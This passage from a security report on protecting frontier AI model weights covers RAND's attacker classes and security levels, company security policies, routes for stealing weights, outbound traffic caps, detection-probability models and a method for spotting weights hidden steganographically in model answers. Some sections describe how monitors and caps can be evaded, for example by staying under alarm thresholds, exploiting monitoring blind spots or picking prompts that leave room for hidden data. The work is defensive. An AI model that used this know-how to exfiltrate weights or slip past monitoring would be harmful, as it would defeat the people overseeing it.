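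The report identifies 44 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could obtain insights, in nine categories. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats, such as spying through personal contacts, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people and systems hold a complete insight. The report defines five security levels for insights, separate from the five for weights. Protecting insights first requires securing the weights to an appropriate level, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods used to create them. A developer might still reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

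A safety argument has to cover insights if they would make training an equivalent model affordable for the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, methods two years ahead of the public ones cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(24/8) = 8. If an equivalent of the biology model would cost $400 million to train with public methods (an invented figure), it would cost $50 million with the stolen ones.

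That makes no difference to a novice with $30,000. A state that can spend $400 million doesn't need the stolen insights, though they would save it money and perhaps time. The insights are in scope for attackers in between, such as a company with $100 million to spend. They are also in scope if the safety argument relies on the developer's lead, for example by assuming that society will have two years to prepare before anyone else has a similar model.

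Knowledge of training methods can also bring other files into scope. A developer might exclude the base model because a thief would have to spend too much to turn it into a capable assistant. This assumes the thief doesn't have the developer's later training methods, so the safety case would also have to cover the secrecy of those methods.

### What an inventory of copies should record

Anthropic's published inventory groups its models by how people use them, what they can do and whether they might have dangerous goals. That suits a report on overall risk, but a custody claim needs a list of individual files and their locations. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the EU code calls for a similar list, a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store model parameters.

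Each entry should identify the file by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, because a product name can cover many files and several products can share a file. Rounding the weights changes the hash, so the entry should also name the parent model. It should record where the file is physically stored, which organisation controls the machine, which people and software can read the file, and where any encryption key is kept. For the scope test, it should record what a thief would still have to do and the evidence for that estimate. It should also list the safety cases that depend on the file and give the file's deletion date.

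Part of such an inventory for the biology example might look like this, with all details invented.

| File | Holder | Work left for a thief | In scope? | Delete by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights, 8-bit | Cloud provider | Remove refusals, set up servers | Yes | End of service |
| Version without refusals | Outside evaluator | Set up servers | Yes | End of test |
| Encrypted backup of final weights | Developer, second site | Get the key, then as for the final weights | Yes, with the key | End of service |
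| Checkpoint from 20% of training | Developer, archive | Most of the training run; failed biology tests after fine-tuning | No, for attackers who can't pay for the run | Next review |
| Input classifier | Cloud provider | Practise jailbreaks, then attack the service | Yes, if evasion time drops enough | On replacement |

The full list would be useful to a thief, so a developer has good reason to show it only to reviewers. The reviewers should ask how the developer knows the list is complete. Staff copy files for experiments and forget them, so the developer needs to search its storage for large files that aren't on the list, and search separately for adapters and other small files that the first search would miss.

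## Which attackers must be kept out, and how much security that takes

Even after a developer has inventoried the files it must guard, the premise that the weights are secure is incomplete until the developer names the attackers it covers. Good passwords and a locked server room may stop a hobbyist but not a foreign intelligence service that has recruited an engineer. RAND's 2024 report on weight security provides a commonly used vocabulary for naming attackers. It sorts them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of the same number.

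### Five classes of attacker

The table condenses RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in their report on algorithmic insights.

| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
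| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

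The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several rows. A skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it runs a low-priority attack. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, so the class a developer faces from such a state depends on how badly the state wants the weights.

The budgets understate what attackers in the top classes can do, because they cover only a single operation. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which might not cover salaries. But these attackers also have infrastructure from earlier work, can intercept communications and have legal cover from their government. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the price of an attack, because a state that has already built a tool can reuse it cheaply.

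RAND's OC3 class includes both outside gangs, which have money and skill but no access, and insiders such as senior researchers, who may have little money or skill but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them together because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and compiled 38 methods of attack. Experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with basic protection. A defence against an attack generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. The scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion, not measured success rates. The team then adjusted the levels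 to account for how the defences work together. Each level includes all the defences in the levels below it.

**SL1** is roughly what a company gets from ordinary good practice. It includes access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates and the physical security of a commercial cloud provider. RAND considers this sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

At **SL2**, the developer applies industry best practice thoroughly. It keeps weights only on servers, stores all encryption keys in a key management system, and monitors copies of the weights across its network. Outside reviewers test the defences, and qualified security staff are always available. The threat model doesn't include insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

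**SL3** adds protection from insiders, mainly by letting fewer people reach the weights, and in fewer ways. Staff work with the model through a restricted interface that makes copying harder, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. The developer runs an insider-threat programme, plants decoys to expose intruders, and pays an elite outside team to attack the system, giving the team access to its design and code. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, because attackers at this level may have access or skills the developer didn't expect.

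**SL4** moves the most critical protections from software into hardware. The hardware physically limits how fast data can leave the weight store. Confidential computing, where available, shields the weights from the rest of the machine while the model runs. The developer also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and maintains four independent layers of security.

SL5 has eight layers of security. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters the site is supervised, and engineers prove mathematically that the design of key hardware behaves as specified (formal verification). RAND also asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

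RAND defines SL5, its highest security level, more tentatively than SL1 to SL4. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers in question, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. A safety case that relies on SL5 should keep that qualification.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They were also split over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

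RAND presents the measures as estimated minimums, not as a standard that an auditor could check, so for now two companies could both claim SL3 and mean different things by it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Some are now in preparation. A July workshop agenda from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the draft SL5 standard and a government framework for AI data centres.

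### Matching the level to the harm

RAND's levels don't settle how much security a particular model needs. A developer can work that out from the safety case in four steps:

1. Name the harm that the case is meant to exclude.
2. Name the people who would commit it.
3. Ask whether they could steal the weights themselves, or receive them from a thief who could.
4. Set the security level by the strongest relevant thief.

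In symbols, let H be the people who would commit the harm, and let c(j) be the class number of a possible thief j. The level needed is

L = max { c(j) : j is in H, or a copy stolen by j could plausibly reach H }

The formula takes the maximum because one successful theft is enough to cause the harm. If nine of ten possible thieves are amateurs and the tenth is a criminal syndicate that would sell the weights to anyone, SL1 protects against the amateurs, but the harm is still possible because the syndicate could steal the weights.

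In the third step, it is easy to overlook onward transfer, in which a thief passes stolen weights to others. This possibility is a reason for stronger security than would be needed to keep out only the people who would do the damage. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could redistribute an unconstrained version of the model at scale.

Leaked model weights have circulated widely before. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. The cases were a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Someone posted Meta's model online after the company shared it with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required an expert hacker, and afterwards people who had never been given access could download the files.

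A state that steals model weights may fail to keep them from other attackers. The US National Security Agency is very capable, yet a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit taken from it, which helped the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017. RAND reports that WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. An exploit is easier to steal and share than a frontier model because it is far smaller, but a developer should still be slow to assume that a state would keep stolen weights secure.

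If the third step counted every possible transfer, it would require every developer to reach SL5, since a state could in principle give stolen weights to anyone. The developer therefore has to judge which transfers are likely enough to matter. A criminal group that sells stolen data for a living is an obvious source. An intelligence service that wants exclusive use of a model is a less likely one, but it could have the model stolen from it, employ a leaker or decide to give the model to an ally. The safety case should state this judgement, because a reviewer who disagrees with it may conclude that a different security level is needed.

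SL3 is a sensible minimum for preventing any harm that a public leak would enable, because every developer has employees. RAND puts them in OC3, the category of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop, and a single employee who publishes the weights makes them available to every attacker who has the hardware to run them.

#### A terrorist group seeking biological help

Suppose the safety case in the biology example has to exclude a terrorist attack with a known pathogen. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, so preventing direct theft by one of them already requires SL3. A cell of three people with no hacking skills is closer to OC1. A developer who considered only the cell's own ability to steal the weights might stop at SL1.

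But the cell could buy a copy from a criminal group or download one that an employee had leaked, which brings the required level back up to SL3. A government might also share the weights with a group it sponsors, or fail to protect the copy it stole. Unless the developer can give good reasons to dismiss both possibilities, the procedure leads to SL4. It leads to SL5 only if a state is likely to make this model a top priority and then let the weights spread.

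#### A criminal group seeking cyber tools

Here the harm might be a series of ransomware attacks that criminals prepare with the model's help. The leading criminal hacker groups are in OC3, so the developer needs at least SL3 even if nobody passes the weights on. Less capable criminals often buy or rent their tools, so a thief could sell them access to the stolen model.

States are also harder to separate from criminals in this case. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends around $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and its hackers are well known for stealing money. A state that steals for profit belongs in H, the group that would commit the harm. The developer then needs SL4 to guard against direct theft by that state, whether or not it expects states to pass stolen weights to others.

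#### A state

If a state would commit the harm itself, transfer matters little and the choice is usually between SL4 and SL5, depending on how much the state would gain from stealing the model. A model slightly better than the state's own might attract a standard operation. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard with a model close to fully automating AI research in mind. Such a model could help its owner build better models quickly, which might make it worth a top-priority operation.

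A developer could object that the state doesn't need the model. That may be right for a known pathogen, because a state with its own weapons programme can hire biologists. Under the previous section's scope test, the state already has the resources to gain the ability by public means. The objection is much weaker for automated AI research if no public model can do it.

The developer's own government may also want the weights. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. But RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for domestic operations.

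### Where published policies draw the line

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is a useful test of the procedure because it specifies which attackers it covers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and a few other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. This reasoning deals well with what a state would do with the weights, but it doesn't address what somebody else might do with the state's copy.

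In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop. According to the update log of Anthropic (2026), the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote, but it is important because the footnote counts insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with this access and a grudge is therefore outside the scope of ASL-3, but is one of the people SL3 is meant to stop.

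Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, did include defences against such an engineer: temporary access with a colleague's approval, research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and fake model weights as decoys. Most of these closely resemble RAND's measures for SL3. But a company can have defences against an attacker without claiming that they are sufficient, so a safety case that cited ASL-3 would need a separate argument about insiders with access.

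Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Since version 3.0, the policy has recommended SL4 to the industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a section of industry-wide recommendations. A recommendation to the industry is weaker than a unilateral commitment to reach SL4, so it can't support a claim that Anthropic's own weights have that protection. In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

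The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links its thresholds to RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The SL2 recommendation for biology fits the company's view that the people who would gain most are unlikely to steal the weights themselves. Under the matching procedure, SL2 is too low unless the developer can also rule out leaks by insiders and sales by criminal groups. The SL4 recommendation is one level below the SL5 that Thiergart and colleagues propose for much the same ability.

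The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability level. It describes the controls by type, such as access management and layered defences, but does not tie them to RAND's levels. The fourth step is therefore difficult for an outsider, who can see that a more dangerous model gets more protection but cannot see which attackers that protection is meant to stop.

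Under the EU's code of practice, signatories instead set their own "security goal", which names the attackers their measures are intended to stop. The goal must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for states, and any others the company should expect given what its models can do. In effect, each company carries out the second and third steps itself. The code doesn't specify how much access the insiders may have.

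*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded twelve company frameworks, partly on whether each risk threshold had a corresponding security threshold. This link matters for a safety case because a company can describe both dangerous capabilities and good security without committing to have the security in place when the capabilities arrive. The companies' overall scores, which cover much more than security, ranged from 8% to 35%.

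### Whether a cloud host's staff are in scope

Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own AI models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this conflicts with ASL-3. Anthropic had promised to protect its models' weights from corporate espionage teams, with no exemption for teams at the companies that host the models, and the weights can be no safer than the machines that hold them. Habryka thought that determined senior people at a host could probably obtain the weights, and concluded that Anthropic was likely in breach of its policy.

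Jason Clinton, a senior member of Anthropic's security team, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions for them. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His reply leaves open whether the standard is meant to stop the people who control the machines in those environments.

The policy can be read in two ways. If a host's employees are outsiders, a group of them acting for their employer is a corporate espionage team and falls within the policy's scope. If they are insiders, the May 2025 change excludes anyone with access to systems that process the weights, which would include many of the people best placed to steal them. The second reading is awkward because "insider" in a company's policy would normally mean someone who works for that company. But this report's definition of an insider,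 a person with legitimate access to the systems that hold the weights, would include some of the host's staff.

RAND's framework doesn't resolve this either. At SL3, a developer's suppliers must have security to match its own, which helps if a rogue technician acts alone but not if the supplier's management is behind the theft. Confidential computing, the measure most relevant to a dishonest host, only appears at SL4, and it has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues report that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor. They also report that commercial products don't claim to resist physical attacks, which matters here because a cloud host has physical possession of both the chips and the processor.

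The practical objection to Habryka's argument is that if customers learned a large cloud company had stolen from one of them, many would leave and prosecutors might investigate. This is a reasonable argument about motive, and a safety case could use it, but the case should state it as an assumption about the host's conduct, separate from any claim that the host is technically unable to copy the weights.

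### Whether SL5 can be reached

RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Developers would need new equipment, such as secure hardware modules designed for AI, and probably help from the national security community. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it cited RAND's conclusion and gave SL5 as an example of a safeguard that a company may be unable to achieve on its own.

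The verdict still leaves room for progress. RAND's team avoided measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the obstacles it describes are mostly engineering, time and cost. Sella Nevo, who led the work, later argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

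Thiergart and colleagues have gone furthest in working out what SL5 would involve. Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a developer to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

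In the proposed design, developers train and study their models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in smaller enclaves within that network. Each enclave is inside a single building and can run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Nobody may enter the sensitive areas alone, and two people must authorise critical operations on the model.

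The draft describes several unsolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. Training data from outside could contain hidden attacks, and the best available methods can't reliably detect attacks by a sophisticated adversary. It's also unclear whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. If not, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

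Timing may be the more serious difficulty. The draft, which is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research, notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI might be one or two years from building its successor without human help. If those forecasts are right, models that need SL5 could arrive before SL5 does. A developer could then either wait or go ahead with weaker security and a safety case that excludes fewer attackers.

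Some evidence suggests that a company will accept a short delay for security. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve protection of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Six weeks is long enough to fix known weaknesses, but meeting the draft's requirements for buildings and chips takes years.

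Security against states is useful even if SL5 proves out of reach. A developer that reached SL4 would likely stop most of a state's standard operations. The state would then have to make the theft one of its few top priorities. Many models won't be worth that, but a handful will be, and SL4 gives less assurance for those.

The draft standard also leaves out the copies that serve the public, which matter most to a hosted service. Its isolated network is for development, training and internal use, and has no outside connections, so it can't run a model that the public reaches over the internet. RAND's own SL5 measures make a similar exception for production use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses part of this gap with a design for buildings that only run finished models. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information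 pass in only one direction. RAND now states that such centres, which it designed to resist advanced state attackers, "can be built today with proven technologies", but it recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for consumer chatbots. A developer whose model calls for SL5 might therefore be able to protect its internal copies, or those it runs for a few government customers, some years before it could protect a public service to the same standard.

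## How weights could leave, and what slows or reveals the transfer

Whichever attackers a developer means to stop, they can take many different routes to the weights. RAND sorts its 38 methods of attack into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether
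- attacks specific to AI systems
- nontrivial access to data or networks, which includes eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Most of the exceptions are specific to AI, and RAND included those if most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge.

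The categories are often separate routes to the same file, so a developer with excellent login security, for example, can still lose its model through a supplier. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the abilities of criminals and insiders but feasible for states, and a developer that tests its security only against ordinary hackers won't encounter them.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the first four categories, which cover ordinary digital security. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and spying. They agreed mainly that there was large uncertainty about AI-specific attacks. A claim that the weights are secure is therefore better supported for some routes than for others.

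### Fewer copies and narrower access

The simplest defence is to keep the weights in fewer places. RAND recommends a small number of centrally managed stores from which researchers cannot make extra copies. Other defences depend on this, because a developer can't monitor a copy it has forgotten. This defence fails if even one stray copy remains, and it is hard to apply to a popular service, which needs the weights on many machines.

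A developer can also narrow what people are able to do with each copy. Most staff who use a model don't need to read its weights. RAND offers three options for those who need more than ordinary answers:

- They use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse for copying.
- They run any code they like, in an environment that limits how much data can come out.
- They work freely in a room with no network connection, and no storage device enters or leaves.

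Each option has a weakness. A function can look harmless but reveal the weights over many uses, so reviewers have to look for more than direct copying. The closed room is expensive to scale, and RAND expects that keeping hidden electronics out will become harder.

An output limit has to cap the combined total for all users. RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to copy out a 1-terabyte model, but 50 researchers working together, or one intruder in control of all 50 accounts, would need only 20 months. RAND's other example, a combined limit of 1% of the weights per year, would prevent such a theft.

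These restrictions also hinder research, including safety research. Many existing workflows require full access to the weights, so they fit none of the three options. RAND's examples include popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

### Approval by more than one person

If sensitive actions need two people's approval, a single dishonest or deceived employee can't carry them out. RAND calls for at least two approvals for changes to sensitive code, and several for each authorised copy of the full weights, including one from a senior executive.

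Two-person approval fails if the two people collude, if the second approves without looking, or if an attacker controls both accounts. To address the last problem, RAND's higher security levels impose a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that governs access to the weights, so staff have time to block a change that an intruder proposed and approved overnight. An emergency override can also defeat the safeguard if it lets one person skip the approval.

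Colleagues may also notice a problem that the approval system misses. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but the figure doesn't cover employees who were never caught.

### Isolated hardware and encrypted computation

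Software controls fail if an attacker takes over the software. Hardware isolation puts the weights on separate machines with a few defined connections to the outside. For its stricter security levels, RAND wants those connections to pass through simple devices that can't run arbitrary code. This leaves an intruder much less to attack, but it offers little protection against a trusted person inside the building. In 2024, RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide hardware isolation.

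An isolated machine still has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing, which RAND asks for at SL4, does this inside a sealed-off part of the hardware called an enclave. RAND sets three conditions for this to keep weights secret:

1. The enclave resists physical attack.
2. The encryption key originates inside the enclave and never leaves it.
3. The enclave runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed in advance, and that code outputs nothing except the model's answers.

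RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but the versions available for AI chips in mid-2024 did not meet the first condition. Academic researchers with physical access to the machine have since defeated the protection on widely used server processors. Chips can also leak information through side channels, such as timing or electromagnetic emissions, and RAND's experts differed widely on how feasible these are to exploit. For now, confidential computing better supports claims of security against remote intruders than against someone who can open the server.

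*AI Security Priorities* includes a research agenda for secure hardware, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. In its ranking of the most important work, confidential computing is fourth, a tamper-proof module for weights is eighth, and formal verification of security properties is ninth. Formal verification here means building mechanisms that provably prevent an AI system from taking specific dangerous actions, such as unauthorised exfiltration.

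RAND described a similar module in 2024. The device would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. Organisations already protect especially valuable encryption keys in much the same way. A model is harder to protect this way because it is far larger than a key and runs across many chips that constantly exchange data.

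RAND knew of no working version of the module. It also did not settle how a developer would copy weights to new modules when demand rose, or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from many answers. The module appears on a 2026 research agenda, which suggests that it is still not ready.

The agenda ranks a shared hub of security resources first for cost-effectiveness, and none of the three hardware and verification projects is in its top six. It discloses that some of its authors have commercial interests. One co-founded Watertight AI, whose products align closely with the recommendation on formal verification. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, is also a senior author of the agenda, so the agenda's support for secure hardware is not fully independent of RAND's.

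### File size and limits on outbound traffic

The weights of a frontier model can take up a terabyte or more, which helps the defender. A file that large takes time to move, and the transfer stands out because most of what staff and customers legitimately take from the system is small.

A developer can slow the transfer further by capping outbound traffic. For protection against states, RAND suggests enforcing the cap in hardware, for example with cables of limited capacity, so that an intruder who controls the software still can't exceed it. In RAND's example, the cap limits each year's outbound traffic to 5% of the size of the weights, so a complete copy would take 20 years.

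The 20-year figure is too optimistic because a thief may not need a complete copy at full precision. RAND advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, which cuts the time from 20 years to two. Research published in 2026 also found that compressing the weights makes theft easier. RAND accepts that such limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

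The bigger difficulty is that a hosted service has to send data out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that traffic in and out of providers' data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. For a 1-terabyte model, RAND's 5% limit is 50 gigabytes a year, which a service sending out 300 gigabytes a day would reach in four hours. The developer could spread the service over thousands of separately capped machines, but an intruder who controlled all of them could take a small piece of the weights from each.

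RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limiting how much data can leave a system that holds the weights. Some thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be right, but for different copies of the weights. A cap seems practical for a research store that sends out little data, and much less practical for the public service. Capping network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

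### Transfer time and the chance of detection

A simple model shows how size, speed and monitoring interact. If a thief moves a file of size S at a rate r per day that doesn't trigger an immediate alarm, the transfer takes

T = S / r

days. If the developer has a probability p of detecting the transfer on any given day, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is

(1 − p)^T

If a 1-terabyte file leaves at 10 gigabytes a day, with a 2% chance of detection each day (all invented figures), the transfer takes 100 days and the thief has about a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed. A file a quarter of the size takes 25 days, which raises the chance to about 60%. A reduced-precision copy can therefore be much easier to steal than the original, even if the developer guards both equally well.

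The formula assumes that p is the same every day and that each day's chance of detection is independent of the others. In practice, a monitor that misses a transfer on Monday will often miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitoring has a complete blind spot for the thief's route, and otherwise p is 4%. The average p is still 2%, but the chance of ever detecting the transfer can't exceed 50%. Detection also has to come early enough for the developer to stop the transfer. The table shows both effects.

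| Assumption | 1 TB, 100 days | 250 GB, 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2% every day | 13% | 60% |
| p = 2%, and stopping the transfer takes 10 days | 16% | 74% |
| 50% chance of a blind spot, otherwise p = 4% | 51% | 68% |

*Chance that the thief gets the whole file, with invented inputs.*

If monitoring may have a blind spot, a large file loses most of its security advantage, because the extra days of transfer don't make detection more likely on a route the monitoring doesn't cover. A developer who relies on file size therefore needs evidence that its monitoring covers the route, as well as an estimate of p.

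The detection probability also depends on speed. Suppose it is proportional to the amount of data moved each day, so that p = kr for some constant k. Then, for small p,

(1 − kr)^(S/r) ≈ e^(−kS)

If p, the daily chance of detection, is proportional to the transfer speed, the total risk of detection depends only on the file size, because a slower thief is less likely to trigger an alarm on any one day but needs more days. Real monitoring rarely works this way. If an alarm goes off only above a fixed threshold, a thief who stays below it can take as long as necessary. If routine checks find the intruder regardless of traffic, p is the same at every speed, so a slower thief runs more risk. A cautious safety case would include estimates of p at several speeds and use the speed that gives the thief the best chance.

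The speed of a leak affects what the developer can do about it. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish a leak that finishes before staff can react, one that takes days or weeks and that staff might interrupt, and one so slow that the model may be out of date by the end. The slowest kind is less worrying for a company concerned about competitors than for one concerned about weapons, because a model that could help a novice produce a pathogen can still do so two years later.

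### Checking the model's answers for hidden data

If a service has to send out large amounts of text, an intruder who controls its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers for an accomplice to collect. Hiding data in innocent material is called steganography. A filter that looks for strange text may miss the hidden data because the altered answers can still read naturally.

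Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting this by recomputing answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then picks one using pseudorandom numbers from a starting value called a seed. A second run with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should pick almost the same tokens. Small differences remain because chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. In the researchers' experiments, these differences left the next token undetermined in only about 2% of cases.

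The system works in four steps:

1. A gateway between the model's servers and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server takes a random sample from the log and recomputes it with a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each token, this server estimates how likely an honest run would have been to produce it, and flags the unlikely ones.
4. The security team investigates significant discrepancies.

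Checking takes less computing time than generating the text, because the checker can process all the tokens of the finished answer at once. The sample can also be fairly small. If 1% of messages contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

To avoid being flagged, an intruder can use only tokens the checker would accept. If the checker would accept m different tokens at some point in the text, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ m bits, which is one bit for two tokens and zero if only one is acceptable. The sum of these limits over the whole text is the most that can leak, whatever the hiding method.

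Rinberg and colleagues tested the approach on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On the largest model, it capped the data a thief could smuggle out at less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise have carried, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

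With p = 2%, that would cut the chance of finishing unnoticed from 98% to about 2%. But other defences would have to provide the 2% daily chance of detection, since this system doesn't catch a thief who stays below the ceiling.

The false-positive rate is unclear. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. If the rate is per token, a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at 1%, while only about one answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01%.

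The tests also used ordinary prompts, whereas in the threat model the accomplice can choose them. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker might find prompts that allow more acceptable tokens, which would leave more room for hidden data. Their main tests don't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its text.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder fully controls the model's servers and the messages they send. Their threat model excludes physical theft, side channels and other routes out, such as a developer's laptop. They also assume that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy, and that the intruder can't influence the seeds or predict which messages the server will check. They therefore present the system as one part of a larger defence.

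Some of these assumptions will be hard to meet. An intruder skilled enough to take over the model's servers may also be able to reach the checking server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server largely offline, or running it on a version of the code from before the break-in. The second option requires the developer to know roughly when the break-in happened.

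## How AI progress weakens the premise over time

Whether the weights are secure depends on both the developer's defences and the abilities of whoever might take them, and the developer controls only the defences. Suppose the safety case in the biology example correctly shows that a leading criminal group could not steal the model at release. A year later, that claim may be false because the group has become more capable, even if every gateway and approval rule still works as before. AI progress can make such a claim false by giving attackers better tools, putting capable models inside the developer's own network, and making the weights more valuable while copies spread to more sites.

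### Attackers with AI help

Much of what separates RAND's classes of attacker is skilled labour. An OC3 operation has about ten experienced professionals for several months, and an OC4 operation has 100 specialists for a year. If "several months" means six, that is 5 person-years of work against 100, a factor of 20. Suppose AI agents take over a share a of the work at negligible cost. The people only have to do the remaining 1 − a, so the same team can carry out an operation that is larger by a factor of

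1 / (1 − a)

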